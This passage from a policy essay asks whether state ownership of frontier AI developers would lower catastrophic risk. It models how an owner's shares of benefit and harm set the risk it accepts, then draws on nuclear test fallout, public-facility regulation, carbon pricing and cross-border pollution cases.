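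The measures Shulman and Thornley propose include vaccine research, monitoring wastewater for new diseases, arms control and research on AI safety. Together these would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. Shulman and Thornley assume that the measures would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and they value that reduction in three steps.

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five in every nine people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, this saves an average of 181,500 lives.

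2. The lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses for a life is $7 million, which makes those lives worth $1.27 trillion.

3. The government pays at the start, but the lives may be saved only ten years later. Discounting the benefit by 7 percent a year reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive, so the measures are worth about $517 billion to them alone. These assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more likely. If the reduction is that large, each life is valued at $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3 percent, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

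The reduction in risk is the weakest number in the calculation. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and suggesting that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That seems plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a measurement. AI research and governance account for at most about $10 billion of the cost, so the calculation is better evidence for prevention in general than for any particular AI policy.

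A state that only taxes and regulates AI developers has the same citizens to protect as a state that owns a developer, and the same reason to spend money protecting them. Ownership would add direct control over training and release.

The calculation also shows where a purely national view falls short. Shulman and Thornley consider a measure that would achieve the same 0.1-point reduction for $1 trillion. A United States government that counted only the 181,500 American lives would reject it as too expensive. Worldwide, however, the measure would save an average of at least 5 million lives, at no more than $200,000 each, which would make it worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

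### The risk each owner would accept

A state pays the whole cost of the safety measures it buys, so its harm share determines how much it is willing to buy. With a harm share of 4 percent, it pays for a measure only if each dollar prevents at least $25 of harm worldwide. The decision to train or release a dangerous system is different, because the state would also receive part of the gain.

Let p be the probability of catastrophe. An owner goes ahead while

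(1 − p) × gain > p × loss,

where the gain and loss are the ones this owner counts. The two sides are equal when p reaches the owner's acceptable risk, which is

gain / (gain + loss).

Suppose, in invented units, that success would bring the world a gain of 100 and a catastrophe would bring a loss of 10,000. Someone who counted everyone equally would accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 100/10,100, or 1.0 percent. Now suppose that one state's citizens, like Americans, make up about 4 percent of the world's population and so would suffer 4 percent of the loss, but would receive 25 percent of the gain. The state counts a gain of 25 and a loss of 400. A private firm's owners count a gain of only 2, because customers and others receive most of the benefits, and a loss of 5, because their liability is limited.

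| Owner | Gain counted | Loss counted | Benefit share ÷ harm share | Acceptable risk (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world | 100 | 10,000 | 1 | 1.0 |
| State with 25 percent of the gain and 4 percent of the loss | 25 | 400 | 6.25 | 5.9 |
| Private firm | 2 | 5 | 40 | 28.6 |
| State with 4 percent of both | 4 | 400 | 1 | 1.0 |

If the risk is 15 percent, the firm goes ahead but the state with a quarter of the gain stops, so national ownership prevents a terrible gamble. If the risk is 3 percent, this state goes ahead too. The bet is good for its own citizens, with an average gain of about 24 against an average loss of 12, but bad for the world, with an average gain of 97 against an average loss of 300.

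The state is more careful than the firm because it counts more loss relative to gain, not because it counts 80 times as much loss. If 80 identical firms merged, the new company would also count a loss of 400, but it would count a gain of 160 as well, if the world's gain were large enough, and would still accept a risk of 28.6 percent. The state in the last row ignores 96 percent of the harm but accepts the same risk as the whole world, because it also ignores 96 percent of the gain.

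What decides the matter is the ratio of the benefit share to the harm share. The formula can be rewritten to show this:

p / (1 − p) = (benefit share / harm share) × (world's gain / world's loss).

The left-hand side is the odds of catastrophe the owner will accept. An owner with a ratio of 1 accepts odds of 1 to 100. The state with a quarter of the gain has a ratio of 6.25 and accepts 1 to 16, while the firm has a ratio of 40 and accepts 1 to 2.5.

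A takeover therefore makes a developer more careful only if it increases the harm the owner counts by a larger factor than it increases the owner's gain. This is likely in a large country, whose people would suffer a substantial part of any global disaster, but less certain in a small one. A state with 0.1 percent of the world's people would count a loss of 10 units. If owning the developer brought it a gain of 5 units, it would accept a risk of 33.3 percent, which is higher than the private firm it replaced would accept.

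Counting citizens' interests can also greatly increase the gain. Private owners have little financial reason to value a cure beyond what they can charge for it, but a government that serves patients counts the years of life they would gain. Jones describes an earlier study in which he found that, if AI reduces mortality, a society may reasonably take fairly large risks to develop it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) finds that a pause on superintelligence can be in a state's own interest, even if the state has no concern for other countries. The paper defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant fields. In its model, two states choose between racing and pausing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both pause if the harm from losing control is large enough compared with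 the prize. With no rival, the formula above puts the turning point at a loss 5.7 times as large as the gain. In the invented example, the state's loss is 16 times its gain, so it would stop, but the firm's loss is only 2.5 times its gain, so it would continue. A rival can change the state's decision, because each side may race for fear that the other will win.

A pause that serves each state's interest may still end too soon for the world, because each state, like each of Gan's labs, counts only its own losses. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the leader of a two-way race with a planner who counts both competitors' losses. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has a 90 percent chance of being safe, and each competitor would lose 100 if it went wrong. In a winner-takes-all contest, the leader deploys once the prize is worth more than about 22, while the planner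 would wait until it was worth more than about 33. If the prize is between those values, the leader deploys too early even though it fully counts its own expected loss.

### Lives or money

The state's 25 percent share of the gains is roughly the American share of the world's economic output, while its 4 percent share of the losses is the American share of the world's population. A critic could object that the gap between the state and the world comes from measuring gains in money and losses in lives.

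Suppose everything is measured in money, with each life valued at what people in that person's country would pay to protect it. Chevalier notes that European GDP per head and estimates of the value of a European life are both about half the American level. If the same pattern holds elsewhere, American deaths could account for 25 percent of the world's loss. The state's share of the loss would then equal its share of the gain, and it would seem to be as careful as if it counted the whole world's gains and losses.

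The state and the world now agree because the calculation gives less weight to deaths in poorer countries. The state is no more careful than before, since Americans would still lose 400 units and it would still accept a risk of 5.9 percent. But if 400 units are a quarter of the total, the world's loss is only 1,600, and the world's acceptable risk rises from 1.0 to 5.9 percent.

Measuring everything in lives also closes the gap, but in the other direction. Suppose the main benefit of AI is a set of cures that reaches everyone equally. Americans then receive 4 percent of the gain and suffer 4 percent of the loss, so their government accepts the same 1.0 percent as the world.

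So a state takes more risk than the world would want when its citizens can expect a larger share of the gains than of the losses, measured in the same way. National ownership may be designed to create that imbalance. Sanders's June bill, for example, reserves the dividends for Americans. If public ownership raised the state's benefit share from 25 to 50 percent and left its harm share at 4 percent, its acceptable risk would rise from 5.9 to 11.1 percent. This is still lower than the firm's 28.6 percent, but the profits that make public ownership popular would have given the state less reason for caution.

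### Citizens who are not yet born

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent future generations from existing. To test a modest concern for them, Jones adds one generation as large as the present population. Each member counts twice as much as a living person, because they have their whole lives ahead of them, whereas the average American is about 40. This triples the value at stake and raises the best level of spending from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP.

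In the invented example, tripling the state's loss from 400 to 1,200 reduces its acceptable risk from 5.9 to 2.0 percent. The true reduction might be smaller, since future citizens would also inherit the gains if AI went well. The reduction would not apply to a disaster from which the country could recover, such as a long blackout, and it does not help foreigners. If the world's loss also triples, the world's acceptable risk falls to 0.3 percent, and the state still accepts about six times as much risk as the world would.

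A government that serves its citizens should give future people as much weight as those citizens want it to. Shulman and Thornley argue that a democracy could not go much further, because a policy that treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss would require extreme sacrifices from living voters for tiny reductions in risk. They suggest asking what people would willingly pay. If every American contributed $5 a year, the government would have $1.65 billion a year for projects such as refuges where survivors could shelter and later rebuild.

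### Disagreement about the probability

All of these calculations assume a probability of catastrophe, but experts disagree widely about what it is. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) collects several estimates. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio put the probability that AI "turns out catastrophic" at 20 percent. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. These estimates describe somewhat different events, but all are much higher than Jones's baseline of 1 percent.

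A state that accepts a risk of up to 5.9 percent would go ahead if it believed Jones's baseline and stop if it believed Bengio's estimate, though it cares equally about its citizens in both cases. As Roussel and colleagues point out, states act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. If the real risk were 30 percent, a faithful government that believed it was 3 percent would run a system that a selfish company with the correct estimate would shut down.

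The best level of spending on prevention depends less sharply on the estimated risk. In Jones's model, it is 8.3 percent of GDP if the risk is 0.5 percent, 15.8 percent if the risk is 1 percent, and 23.2 percent if the risk is 2 percent. People who disagree about whether to stop could therefore still agree that governments spend too little on safety.

Owning a developer would give officials direct access to its test results and engineers. This could improve their estimate, although a regulator with inspection powers could get much of the same information. This access would not settle the disagreement, because the engineers also disagree, and no test has yet shown how a system more capable than today's would behave.

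Public ownership could also reduce the risk of a dangerous release if it replaced several developers with one. Shulman and Thornley describe a "winner's curse", in which the actors who most underestimate a danger are the most likely to go ahead. Suppose a system is too dangerous to release, and each of five developers has an independent 20 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single owner. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because developers read the same research and tend to make the same mistakes. A private monopolist would reduce this risk just as much as a public one, and in Gan's model it would also slow the race just as much.

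## Whether governments count harm to their own citizens

So far the state in these examples has counted everything its citizens could lose. In practice a few officials decide for it, and harm to citizens is only one of the things they may consider. They may look instead at the cost to the treasury in damages, medical bills and lost taxes. Or they may care mainly about the consequences for themselves, such as a lost election, a stalled career or a criminal charge.

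Suppose a defence agency plans a weapons test that would cause 20 extra deaths from cancer over the next 30 years. Waiting a month for better weather would prevent them, at a cost of $10 million. If a life is worth $7 million, the low value that Shulman and Thornley used, the deaths are a loss of $140 million, so a government that served its citizens would wait. But if each family can claim only $100,000, waiting saves the treasury $2 million, and an agency that considered only its budget would go ahead. The official in charge could miss a promotion this year if the test is delayed, and she will probably have retired before most of the cancers appear.

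Short terms of office help to separate a leader's interests from the public's. An American president leaves after eight years at most, but cancer caused by radiation can take decades to appear. Secrecy separates them further, because voters cannot punish a decision they have never heard of. Legal immunity stops victims from collecting damages, which keeps the cost to the treasury low.

Together these could cancel the advantage of national ownership. The invented state in the previous section counted a gain of 25 and a loss of 400, and accepted a 5.9 percent risk of catastrophe. If its officials counted the whole gain but only a tenth of their citizens' losses, they would accept a risk of 38.5 percent, compared with 28.6 percent for the private firm. To stay more careful than the firm, they would have to count at least about 16 percent of those losses. Officials may discount the gain too,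 which would lower the risk they accept. But they may discount it less than the losses, because a successful system could bring them credit within months, while the harm might come under their successors.

### Fallout from the Nevada tests

The United States tested its largest bombs in the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, but between 1951 and 1962 it also exploded over 100 atomic bombs in the open air in Nevada. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that developed nuclear weapons, planned the tests and the president approved each series, according to Judge Logan's opinion in *Allen v. United States* (1987). The radiation reached people hundreds of miles away, in Idaho and other nearby states, as East Idaho News' *After long fight, Idaho Downwinders stricken by cancer can get compensation* (2026) describes. Many of them now call themselves downwinders.

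Officials knew that fallout could be dangerous. Each test series had a radiological safety officer, and the manager could postpone a test in bad weather. The minutes of the Atomic Energy Commission's *Meeting No. 1060* (1955) record that the commissioners approved safety criteria in February 1955 for protecting the public near the site. Two months later their chairman, Lewis Strauss, attacked "reckless and alarming" predictions about the tests, according to *Dangers from Tests* (1955), a report in the New Zealand newspaper Press. He said Americans had generally received less radiation from the current Nevada tests than they get from nature every few days. That comparison was for Americans in general, so a family directly downwind could learn very little from it about its own dose.

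Cows ate grass dusted with radioactive iodine-131, and children who drank their milk absorbed the iodine in their thyroid glands. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so parents who knew about it could have protected their children cheaply by switching to powdered milk for a few weeks. But a trial judge later found that officials had decided not to test milk "in order to avoid arousing public concern", a finding that Judge Monroe McKay repeated when he concurred with Logan.

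CDC's *Summary of the National Cancer Institute Report* dates the national estimate of fallout doses to 1997, in a study that Congress had ordered. The National Cancer Institute put the average thyroid dose at about 2 rads among roughly 160 million people. A child received far more from a routine thyroid scan in the 1950s, 200 to 300 rads, but the fallout reached almost everyone. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported the institute's estimate that the fallout could have caused between 11,300 and 212,000 thyroid cancers, and added that testing accounts for few cancers compared with other causes. With such a wide range, a patient could hardly prove that a bomb had made her ill, and voters could easily miss the harm.

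### Why the victims could not collect damages

In 1979, after learning of their exposure, nearly 1,200 people sued the government over some 500 deaths and injuries, according to *Allen v. United States* (Monson, 1985), a law review article about the trial. Judge Bruce Jenkins tried 24 of the claims as a sample. He held the government liable in nine, rejected 14 and left one open.

The victims relied on the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the United States for negligence much as they would sue a private person. The act exempts any "discretionary function" (roughly, a decision the law leaves to an official's judgment), "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". Courts now apply this exemption in two steps. The Tenth Circuit (1997), the appeals court that decided the Nevada case, takes these steps from a later Supreme Court ruling.

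1. Did the official have a choice? If a law or a binding policy prescribed exactly what to do, the exemption does not apply.

2. Was it the kind of choice that depends on public policy, such as how to balance safety against cost or national security? If so, the government is immune, however careless the choice was.

The appeals court reversed all nine awards in 1987. Congress had told the Commission to protect health but let it decide how, and nobody could identify a specific safety procedure that its staff had ignored. The plaintiffs argued that the government could have made better plans. Logan thought this "probably correct" but not enough to make the government liable. McKay reluctantly agreed. He listed failures that would normally support a claim for damages, including random monitoring and radiation badges for only some residents, and complained that the rule "the king can do no wrong"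 still prevailed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Roberts v. United States* (1989) records that the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 1988.

Under this rule, an agency with a general duty to keep people safe has more protection from lawsuits than one with a list of tests it must run. If Congress turned OpenAI into a federal agency and let its director choose the safety tests, victims of a catastrophe might recover nothing if the director chose badly. Under private ownership, the company's shareholders could at least lose everything they had invested. In a related case over the bomb tests, a court made the government the defendant in place of its private contractors and then dismissed the claims, so companies working for a state AI project might escape liability too.

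The immunity has limits. Another appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Norris, refused to use it to end a suit by 220 people who had worked at the Nevada site. More recently, the government paid about $17 million to 629 people after jet fuel leaked from a military depot in Hawaii in 2021, according to Maui Now's *Justice Department reports about $17 million paid to nearly 630 plaintiffs*. The average payment was about $27,000.

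### What the treasury paid

Congress created a fund for victims of the Nevada tests with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, 28 years after the last open-air test. Claimants had to show that they had lived in a listed area and developed a listed disease, but not that fallout had caused it. Downwinders received $50,000 each. The payments covered only the south of Utah, as FOX 13's *More Utahns now eligible for downwinder cancer compensation* explains. Downwinders in Idaho and in New Mexico, where the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945, got nothing.

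The act lapsed in 2024. A year later Congress revived it, doubled the payment to downwinders and extended eligibility to everyone who had lived long enough in Utah, Idaho or New Mexico during the testing years and later developed a listed cancer. Some of the new claimants are the children of people who died waiting for compensation. KRWG's *New Mexicans receive first $100K payments under radiation exposure law* (2026) describes a retired teacher whose claim for her own cancer took 38 days, and who then claimed for her father's. Downwinders who had already taken the original $50,000 cannot claim the difference, according to New Mexico Political Report's *Downwinders have a new way to apply for compensation* (2026).

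On claims filed before the expansion, the government has awarded $2.74 billion to 42,594 claimants, half of it to downwinders and most of the rest to uranium workers and test participants (Justice Department, *Awards to Date 04/20/2026*, 2026). The Justice Department (2026) announced in November that awards under the revived act had passed $1 billion, with over 14,000 of more than 67,000 claims approved.

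The totals are substantial, but they would have done little to restrain an official in the 1950s. A payment of $100,000 is 1.4 percent of a life valued at $7 million. An official in 1955 who foresaw that the government would pay a family $100,000 in 2026 would have valued that payment at only about $820, using the 7 percent annual discount rate in Shulman and Thornley's cautious calculation. The fund also pays many people whose cancers had other causes, so its total cost is a poor measure of the harm. It does show that Congress eventually accepted some responsibility, long after the officials who ran the tests had left.

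### Public owners and their regulators

Governments may neglect harm to their own citizens in ordinary public services too, not only in Cold War weapons programmes like the one in Nevada. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, found that publicly owned facilities break the law more often than private ones, even though the public owners can be among those harmed. When an American town owns its water utility, for example, its residents drink the water themselves.

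The study covered 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals regulated under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and 4,277 water utilities regulated under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 11 percent of the power plants, 18 percent of the hospitals and about 89 percent of the utilities. The comparison between government-owned and other facilities accounted for differences such as size, past violations and local poverty.

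| Outcome | Public facilities compared with private ones | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking clean air rules in a given year | 9 percent more likely | Yes |
| Serious or persistent clean air violations | 20 percent more likely | Yes |
| Drinking water: health violations | 14 percent more | Yes |
| Drinking water: monitoring violations | 29 percent more | Yes |
| Fine after a clean air violation | 20 percent less likely | Yes |
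| Any sanction after a clean air violation | Slightly less likely | No |
| Formal action after a drinking water violation | Slightly less likely | No |

The differences look smaller in absolute terms. A public water utility commits about one extra health violation every 50 years. The gap is wider for monitoring violations, such as missed water tests and late reports, so public utilities do worst at the tasks that would reveal a danger. When Konisky and Teodoro added every other kind of large air polluter to the sample, the difference in clean air compliance was no longer statistically significant. Most of the public facilities belonged to local governments, and only 15 of the power plants were federal, so the study is indirect evidence about how a national government would run an AI laboratory.

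Konisky and Teodoro attribute the violations to the politics of paying for compliance. A private utility that needs a new treatment plant can usually pass the cost on to its customers, but a public manager has to persuade politicians to approve the spending.

Regulators have their own reasons to be lenient with public owners. A fine on a city's water utility takes money from the people the regulator is trying to protect. Regulators can rarely close the utility, just as the Environmental Protection Agency could not close the Navy. They may also see public managers as colleagues, and they know that a public agency has political allies who can overturn a penalty. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, lost in court over the environmental damage from its Tellico Dam and then obtained an exemption from Congress.

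Konisky and Teodoro quote an older warning by the political scientists James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal that large public enterprises and widespread public regulation may be incompatible. On that view, people who want strict control of AI might do better to leave its developers in private hands and regulate them tightly. Konisky does not recommend privatization, however. According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), he warned that it can reduce accountability and suggested that public agencies might comply if they had better incentives and more help.

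The Atomic Energy Commission largely supervised itself. The commissioners who wanted the bomb tests also approved the safety plans for them. From 1954 the Commission had to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations while regulating their safety. Congress passed a law in 1974 that abolished the Commission and divided its functions between the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and a separate research and development agency. This gave commercial reactors an independent regulator, but the weapons plants went to the development agency and later to the Department of Energy, which still owns them.

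One of those plants is Hanford, in Washington state, which made plutonium for bombs. In 2018 the state passed a law that presumes that certain illnesses among Hanford workers result from their work. Since 2023, 102 workers have filed new claims, and the department has recommended approving none of them. The state approved three-quarters, and the department appealed all but seven of those approvals. It has spent nearly $12 million contesting claims since 2018, although workers win almost nine in ten of the appeals, according to IBTimes UK's *US Spent Nearly $12M Fighting Compensation Claims From Workers Sickened*. Some of these illnesses may have had other causes, but the agency that ran the plant still treats its former workers' illnesses mainly as a cost to dispute. If a single department trained the country's most capable AI models and certified them as safe, its officials would face the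 same conflict as the old commissioners and might treat victims the same way.

### What public pressure achieved

Defenders of public ownership can answer that the United States did stop testing in the atmosphere, and that a private company would have had no voters to answer to. By the late 1950s fallout had become a national controversy. In 1957 the congressional committee that oversaw the Commission held eight days of public hearings on fallout and its effects on people (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1957). Scientists in St. Louis collected baby teeth and found rising levels of strontium-90, another radioactive product of the tests. Protests grew, and in August 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

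Fear of fallout was only part of the reason for the treaty. The Soviet leaders faced no elections and signed it anyway, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides. France, a democracy, refused to sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974. The treaty also barely constrained the American weapons programme, which moved its tests underground and continued them in Nevada until 1992. Voters stopped the fallout when officials could still test weapons another way. A developer that could make AI safe only by giving up its lead would have no such easy alternative.

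Still, the public pressure was able to do some good because the harm was spread over many tests. More than 100 explosions took place in the twelve years between the first Nevada test and the treaty, but each did only a small part of the damage. If voters end a programme after it has done a tenth of the harm it would eventually do, they avoid the rest, but they can't do this when a single event causes all the harm.

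### A harm that arrives once

Loss of control could be such an event, and voters would then have to act on warnings. Small failures like the break-ins of 2026 might alarm the public in time, but the public knows about those break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them. A state agency with open records might do the same. A secret military project could classify every failure, and the decision not to test milk suggests how officials might justify doing so. Public ownership could therefore weaken the warnings that democratic correction depends on.

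The Nevada comparison is too pessimistic in one respect. Strauss worked in Washington, some 2,000 miles from the test site, but officials who lost control of an AI system might die along with everyone else. Like the founders of a private company, they might be careful for their own sake, but they might take less care to prevent a disaster that would not reach the capital.

An autocrat may look further ahead than an elected president. If he expects to rule for another 30 years, he has reason to avoid a disaster in year 20, and he has a stake in the country's future income, which Olson calls an "encompassing interest". He has less reason to plan ahead if he fears a coup next spring. But his victims have fewer ways to hold him accountable, because they cannot vote him out and would struggle to sue him or publish what happened. The Soviet government hid the 1957 explosion of a nuclear waste tank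 at its Mayak plutonium plant for about three decades, and it blamed tainted meat when an anthrax leak killed people in Sverdlovsk in 1979.

A catastrophe that arrived without warning would remove much of this difference, since a vote or a lawsuit would come too late in either kind of state. Democracies would still hear more about the danger beforehand, because engineers can testify to a legislature or talk to a newspaper if the project is open enough to let them. In an autocracy, an engineer may have to report a failed safety test to a minister who has promised the ruler success. If the minister withholds the report, the ruler will underestimate the danger, even if he wants to protect his country.

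## How harm to foreigners reaches a firm and a state

Even a government that protected its own citizens perfectly would have to decide how much weight to give harm to foreigners. Suppose it can test a new AI system in one of two ways, one that puts ten people in Ohio at risk of death and one that puts ten people in Indonesia at the same risk. The weight on foreigners is the value the government gives an Indonesian life divided by the value it gives an American life. At full weight, which is 1, it has no preference between the tests. At a partial weight of 0.1, it would rather put nine Indonesians at risk than one American. At zero, it would put any number of Indonesians at risk to spare one American the same risk.

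The invented state in the earlier examples gave foreigners zero weight, so its harm share was 4 percent, its citizens' share of the world's loss. If it gave foreigners a weight of 0.1, it would also count a tenth of the other 96 percent, and its harm share would more than triple, to 13.6 percent.

Harm to foreigners may also hurt an owner that does not care about them. If Indonesia bans a developer's products after an accident, the developer loses money even if its directors are indifferent to the harm Indonesians suffered. So a government that protects foreigners may be giving weight to their losses, or it may only be avoiding a loss of its own. Either motive can make it careful, but self-interest does so only when the foreigners have some way to impose that loss.

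### The price of a ton of carbon

Governments rarely state how much weight they give to harm to foreigners, but the United States has come close. When a federal agency compares the costs and benefits of a climate rule, it needs a price for the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide, which economists call the social cost of carbon. A ton emitted in Ohio warms the whole planet, so the price depends on which countries' damage the agency counts.

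Under President Obama, federal agencies counted the worldwide damage from carbon dioxide emissions. In 2017 President Trump disbanded the group that produced their estimates, and agencies began to count only damage inside the United States. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the two methods in 2020. For a ton emitted that year, the global estimate was about $50 and the domestic one about $7, both with future damage discounted at 3 percent a year. The difference of about $43 was harm to foreigners. A rule that cost $20 for each ton it prevented would pass a cost-benefit test if harm to foreigners counted as much as harm to Americans, and fail if it counted for nothing. To pass, the rule would need harm to foreigners to have a weight of about 0.3 or more.

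In 2020 a federal judge in California struck down the repeal of a rule on methane leaks, partly because the Interior Department had ignored damage abroad. In 2021 the Biden administration went back to global estimates of the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide, starting at $51. The Environmental Protection Agency raised its central figure to $190 in 2023 because it lowered the discount rate to 2 percent and used newer research on climate damage. The increase did not reflect greater concern for foreigners, since the earlier estimate already gave them full weight.

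In January 2025 Trump withdrew the estimates and told the agency to consider dropping the calculation from federal decisions. In May the White House budget office told agencies to put a price on greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it. An agency that leaves out the price ignores flood damage in Florida as well as in Bangladesh, so the current policy also gives less weight to harm to Americans.

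Even giving full weight to harm abroad was partly self-interested. Officials argued that this damage would also hurt Americans through trade, migration and threats to military bases, and that other countries would be more likely to count American losses if the United States counted theirs. This reciprocal arrangement makes sense for carbon because every country emits some. It is harder to agree on for frontier AI with a country like Singapore, which builds no frontier models and so has no dangerous training runs to give up in return.

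### Bombs in the Marshall Islands

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear bombs in the Marshall Islands, which it governed from 1947 as a trustee for the United Nations. It had promised to protect the islanders' health, but they were not American citizens and could not vote in American elections. The bombs had a combined yield of about 108 megatons, compared with roughly 1 megaton for all the open-air tests in Nevada. The choice of site is weak evidence that the United States gave little weight to harm to foreigners, since someone who counted everybody equally would also explode the largest bombs where few people lived, and its treatment of the islanders is better evidence.

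The largest test, Castle Bravo, on 1 March 1954, yielded 15 megatons, about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on the atoll of Rongelap, more than 100 miles away. The next day the military evacuated 28 American servicemen from a neighbouring atoll. It evacuated the people of Rongelap a day later, although they had received the higher dose.

The ash also fell on 23 Japanese fishermen aboard the Lucky Dragon, one of whom died that September. The United States needed Japan's friendship, and it paid Japan $2 million within a year, during a wave of Japanese protests against nuclear weapons. Congress did not compensate the people of Rongelap until 1964, when it gave them $950,000.

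In 1986 the Marshall Islands became self-governing under a compact with the United States. The compact provided a $150 million fund and ended the islanders' right to sue. A new Nuclear Claims Tribunal would decide how much each victim deserved. The tribunal's record around 2009, when the money had almost run out, was as follows.

| Type of claim | Awarded | Paid | Share paid (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
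| Illness and injury | $96.6 million | $73.5 million | 76 |
| Loss and contamination of land | About $2.3 billion | $3.9 million | 0.2 |

Roughly 2,000 people received payments for illness, averaging about $36,000 each. That is not far below the $50,000 that Congress first offered to people downwind of the Nevada tests, so the United States gave the islanders' health a weight well above zero. The islanders received almost nothing for land. The land awards may be too high, since a Marshallese tribunal set them and the American government disputes its methods. The government also points out that it has provided more than $600 million in total, including money for clean-up and resettlement.

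The two groups also had different prospects of getting more compensation. When the Nevada fund proved too narrow, victims of the Nevada tests had senators who could widen it. The islanders asked Congress for more in 2000, and the State Department advised against it. In 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case brought by the people of Bikini. A new agreement in 2023 added a $700 million trust fund that can help the affected communities, but the United States still maintains that it settled the nuclear claims in 1986.

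### Dams and sewage upstream

Rivers allow a broader test, because many countries can harm a neighbour downstream. Olmstead and Sigman (2015), in *Damming the Commons*, examined where countries build large dams. A dam provides electricity or irrigation to the country that builds it, but it can leave people downstream with less water, fewer fish and floods at the wrong time of year.

Olmstead and Sigman divided 381 major river basins into 2,725 areas, each inside one country, and mapped 4,594 dams. About 37 percent of the areas had a foreign country downstream. These areas had fewer dams on average than the others, 1.2 compared with 2.0, but they also tended to lie further up their rivers and differed in other ways that affect where engineers can build. They therefore compared areas within the same river basin and accounted for each area's country, size, slope, wetness, population and position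 on the river. In this comparison, areas with a foreign country downstream had 27 percent more dams than similar areas without one.

The reservoirs' capacity was 96 percent larger, but only 36 percent larger if the border lay immediately downstream. Olmstead and Sigman suggest that a dam near a border is less attractive to its builder because the neighbour gets some of the benefits as well as some of the costs. The builder's share of the gain matters as well as its share of the harm, as in the formula for acceptable risk.

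The effect was smaller and only weakly significant when the sample contained only dams with large reservoirs, and it was no longer significant when the sample left out areas next to a border. The figure of 27 percent also does not measure how much weight governments give to foreigners. It suggests that the weight is below 1, but even a government that gave foreigners no weight would build only dams that were worth their cost at home.

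Studies of pollution have had similar results, with similar doubts. Sigman's *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* used data from United Nations monitoring stations to compare rivers that cross borders with rivers that do not. The results suggested that countries' neglect of their neighbours may add substantially to pollution, but the estimates depended on whether the analysis allowed for general differences between countries.

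Trade might protect a country from a neighbour's pollution, since the upstream country could lose business by angering a good customer. *Trade and Pollution in Shared Resources* (Sigman 2002) tested this using 73 stations on shared rivers. It measured pollution by biochemical oxygen demand, which rises when a river contains sewage and other waste that uses up oxygen as it decays. Outside the European Union, when trade between the two countries was twice as large relative to the upstream country's economy, pollution at stations downstream of the border was about 10 percent lower. Sigman judged the effect small and not especially robust.

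Provinces within one country also neglect their neighbours. Pollution by a similar measure was once about 70 percent higher near the borders between Chinese provinces than in the interior, according to a research summary by the American Economic Association. In 2006 the central government announced pollution targets, with penalties for provinces that missed them. By 2010 pollution had fallen by about 2 milligrams per litre more at the borders than elsewhere, closing nearly two-fifths of the original gap. The central government counted harm to people on both sides of a border and could punish either province, but a national owner of frontier AI would have no such authority above it.

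Without one, the people downstream have to bargain. Salt pollution in the Rhine, much of it from potash mines in the French region of Alsace, was on the agenda of the Netherlands and the upstream countries for more than 70 years (Dieperink 2010). Under a 1976 agreement, the Dutch were to pay 34 percent of the cost of reducing the salt and the French 30 percent. A Dutch plant nursery had more success by suing the mining company. The European Court of Justice ruled in 1976 that the nursery could sue in the Netherlands, where the salt had done its damage, and in 1988 the Dutch Supreme Court held the company liable. The French state owned the company, but this did not protect it because selling potash is a commercial business.

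### How foreigners can make a company pay

A private developer that harms people abroad can lose foreign customers. Its engineers may resign out of shame, and its investors may sell their shares because they expect fines. These people can react only to harm they know about, and most of them care more about some victims than others. A developer would worry about losing its German customers but would hardly notice losing every customer in the Marshall Islands, which has about 40,000 people.

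Courts are an uncertain remedy even against a company. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned just over half of the business that ran the plant. An American court sent the victims' case to India, where the government sought about $3.3 billion. Union Carbide settled for $470 million, about 14 percent of the amount sought.

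AI adds further obstacles. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that liability law based on national territory is increasingly inadequate for harms that cross borders. Tran cites an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. He did not pursue the claim, but it would have raised difficult questions about which court should hear it and which country's law should apply. Tran also imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. Patients given false information by the chatbot may have a claim against the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

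Regulators have more power because they can close a market. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The fine for breaking these rules can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. The threat of a fine can protect people in Europe, and some of the precautions companies take in response will also protect people elsewhere.

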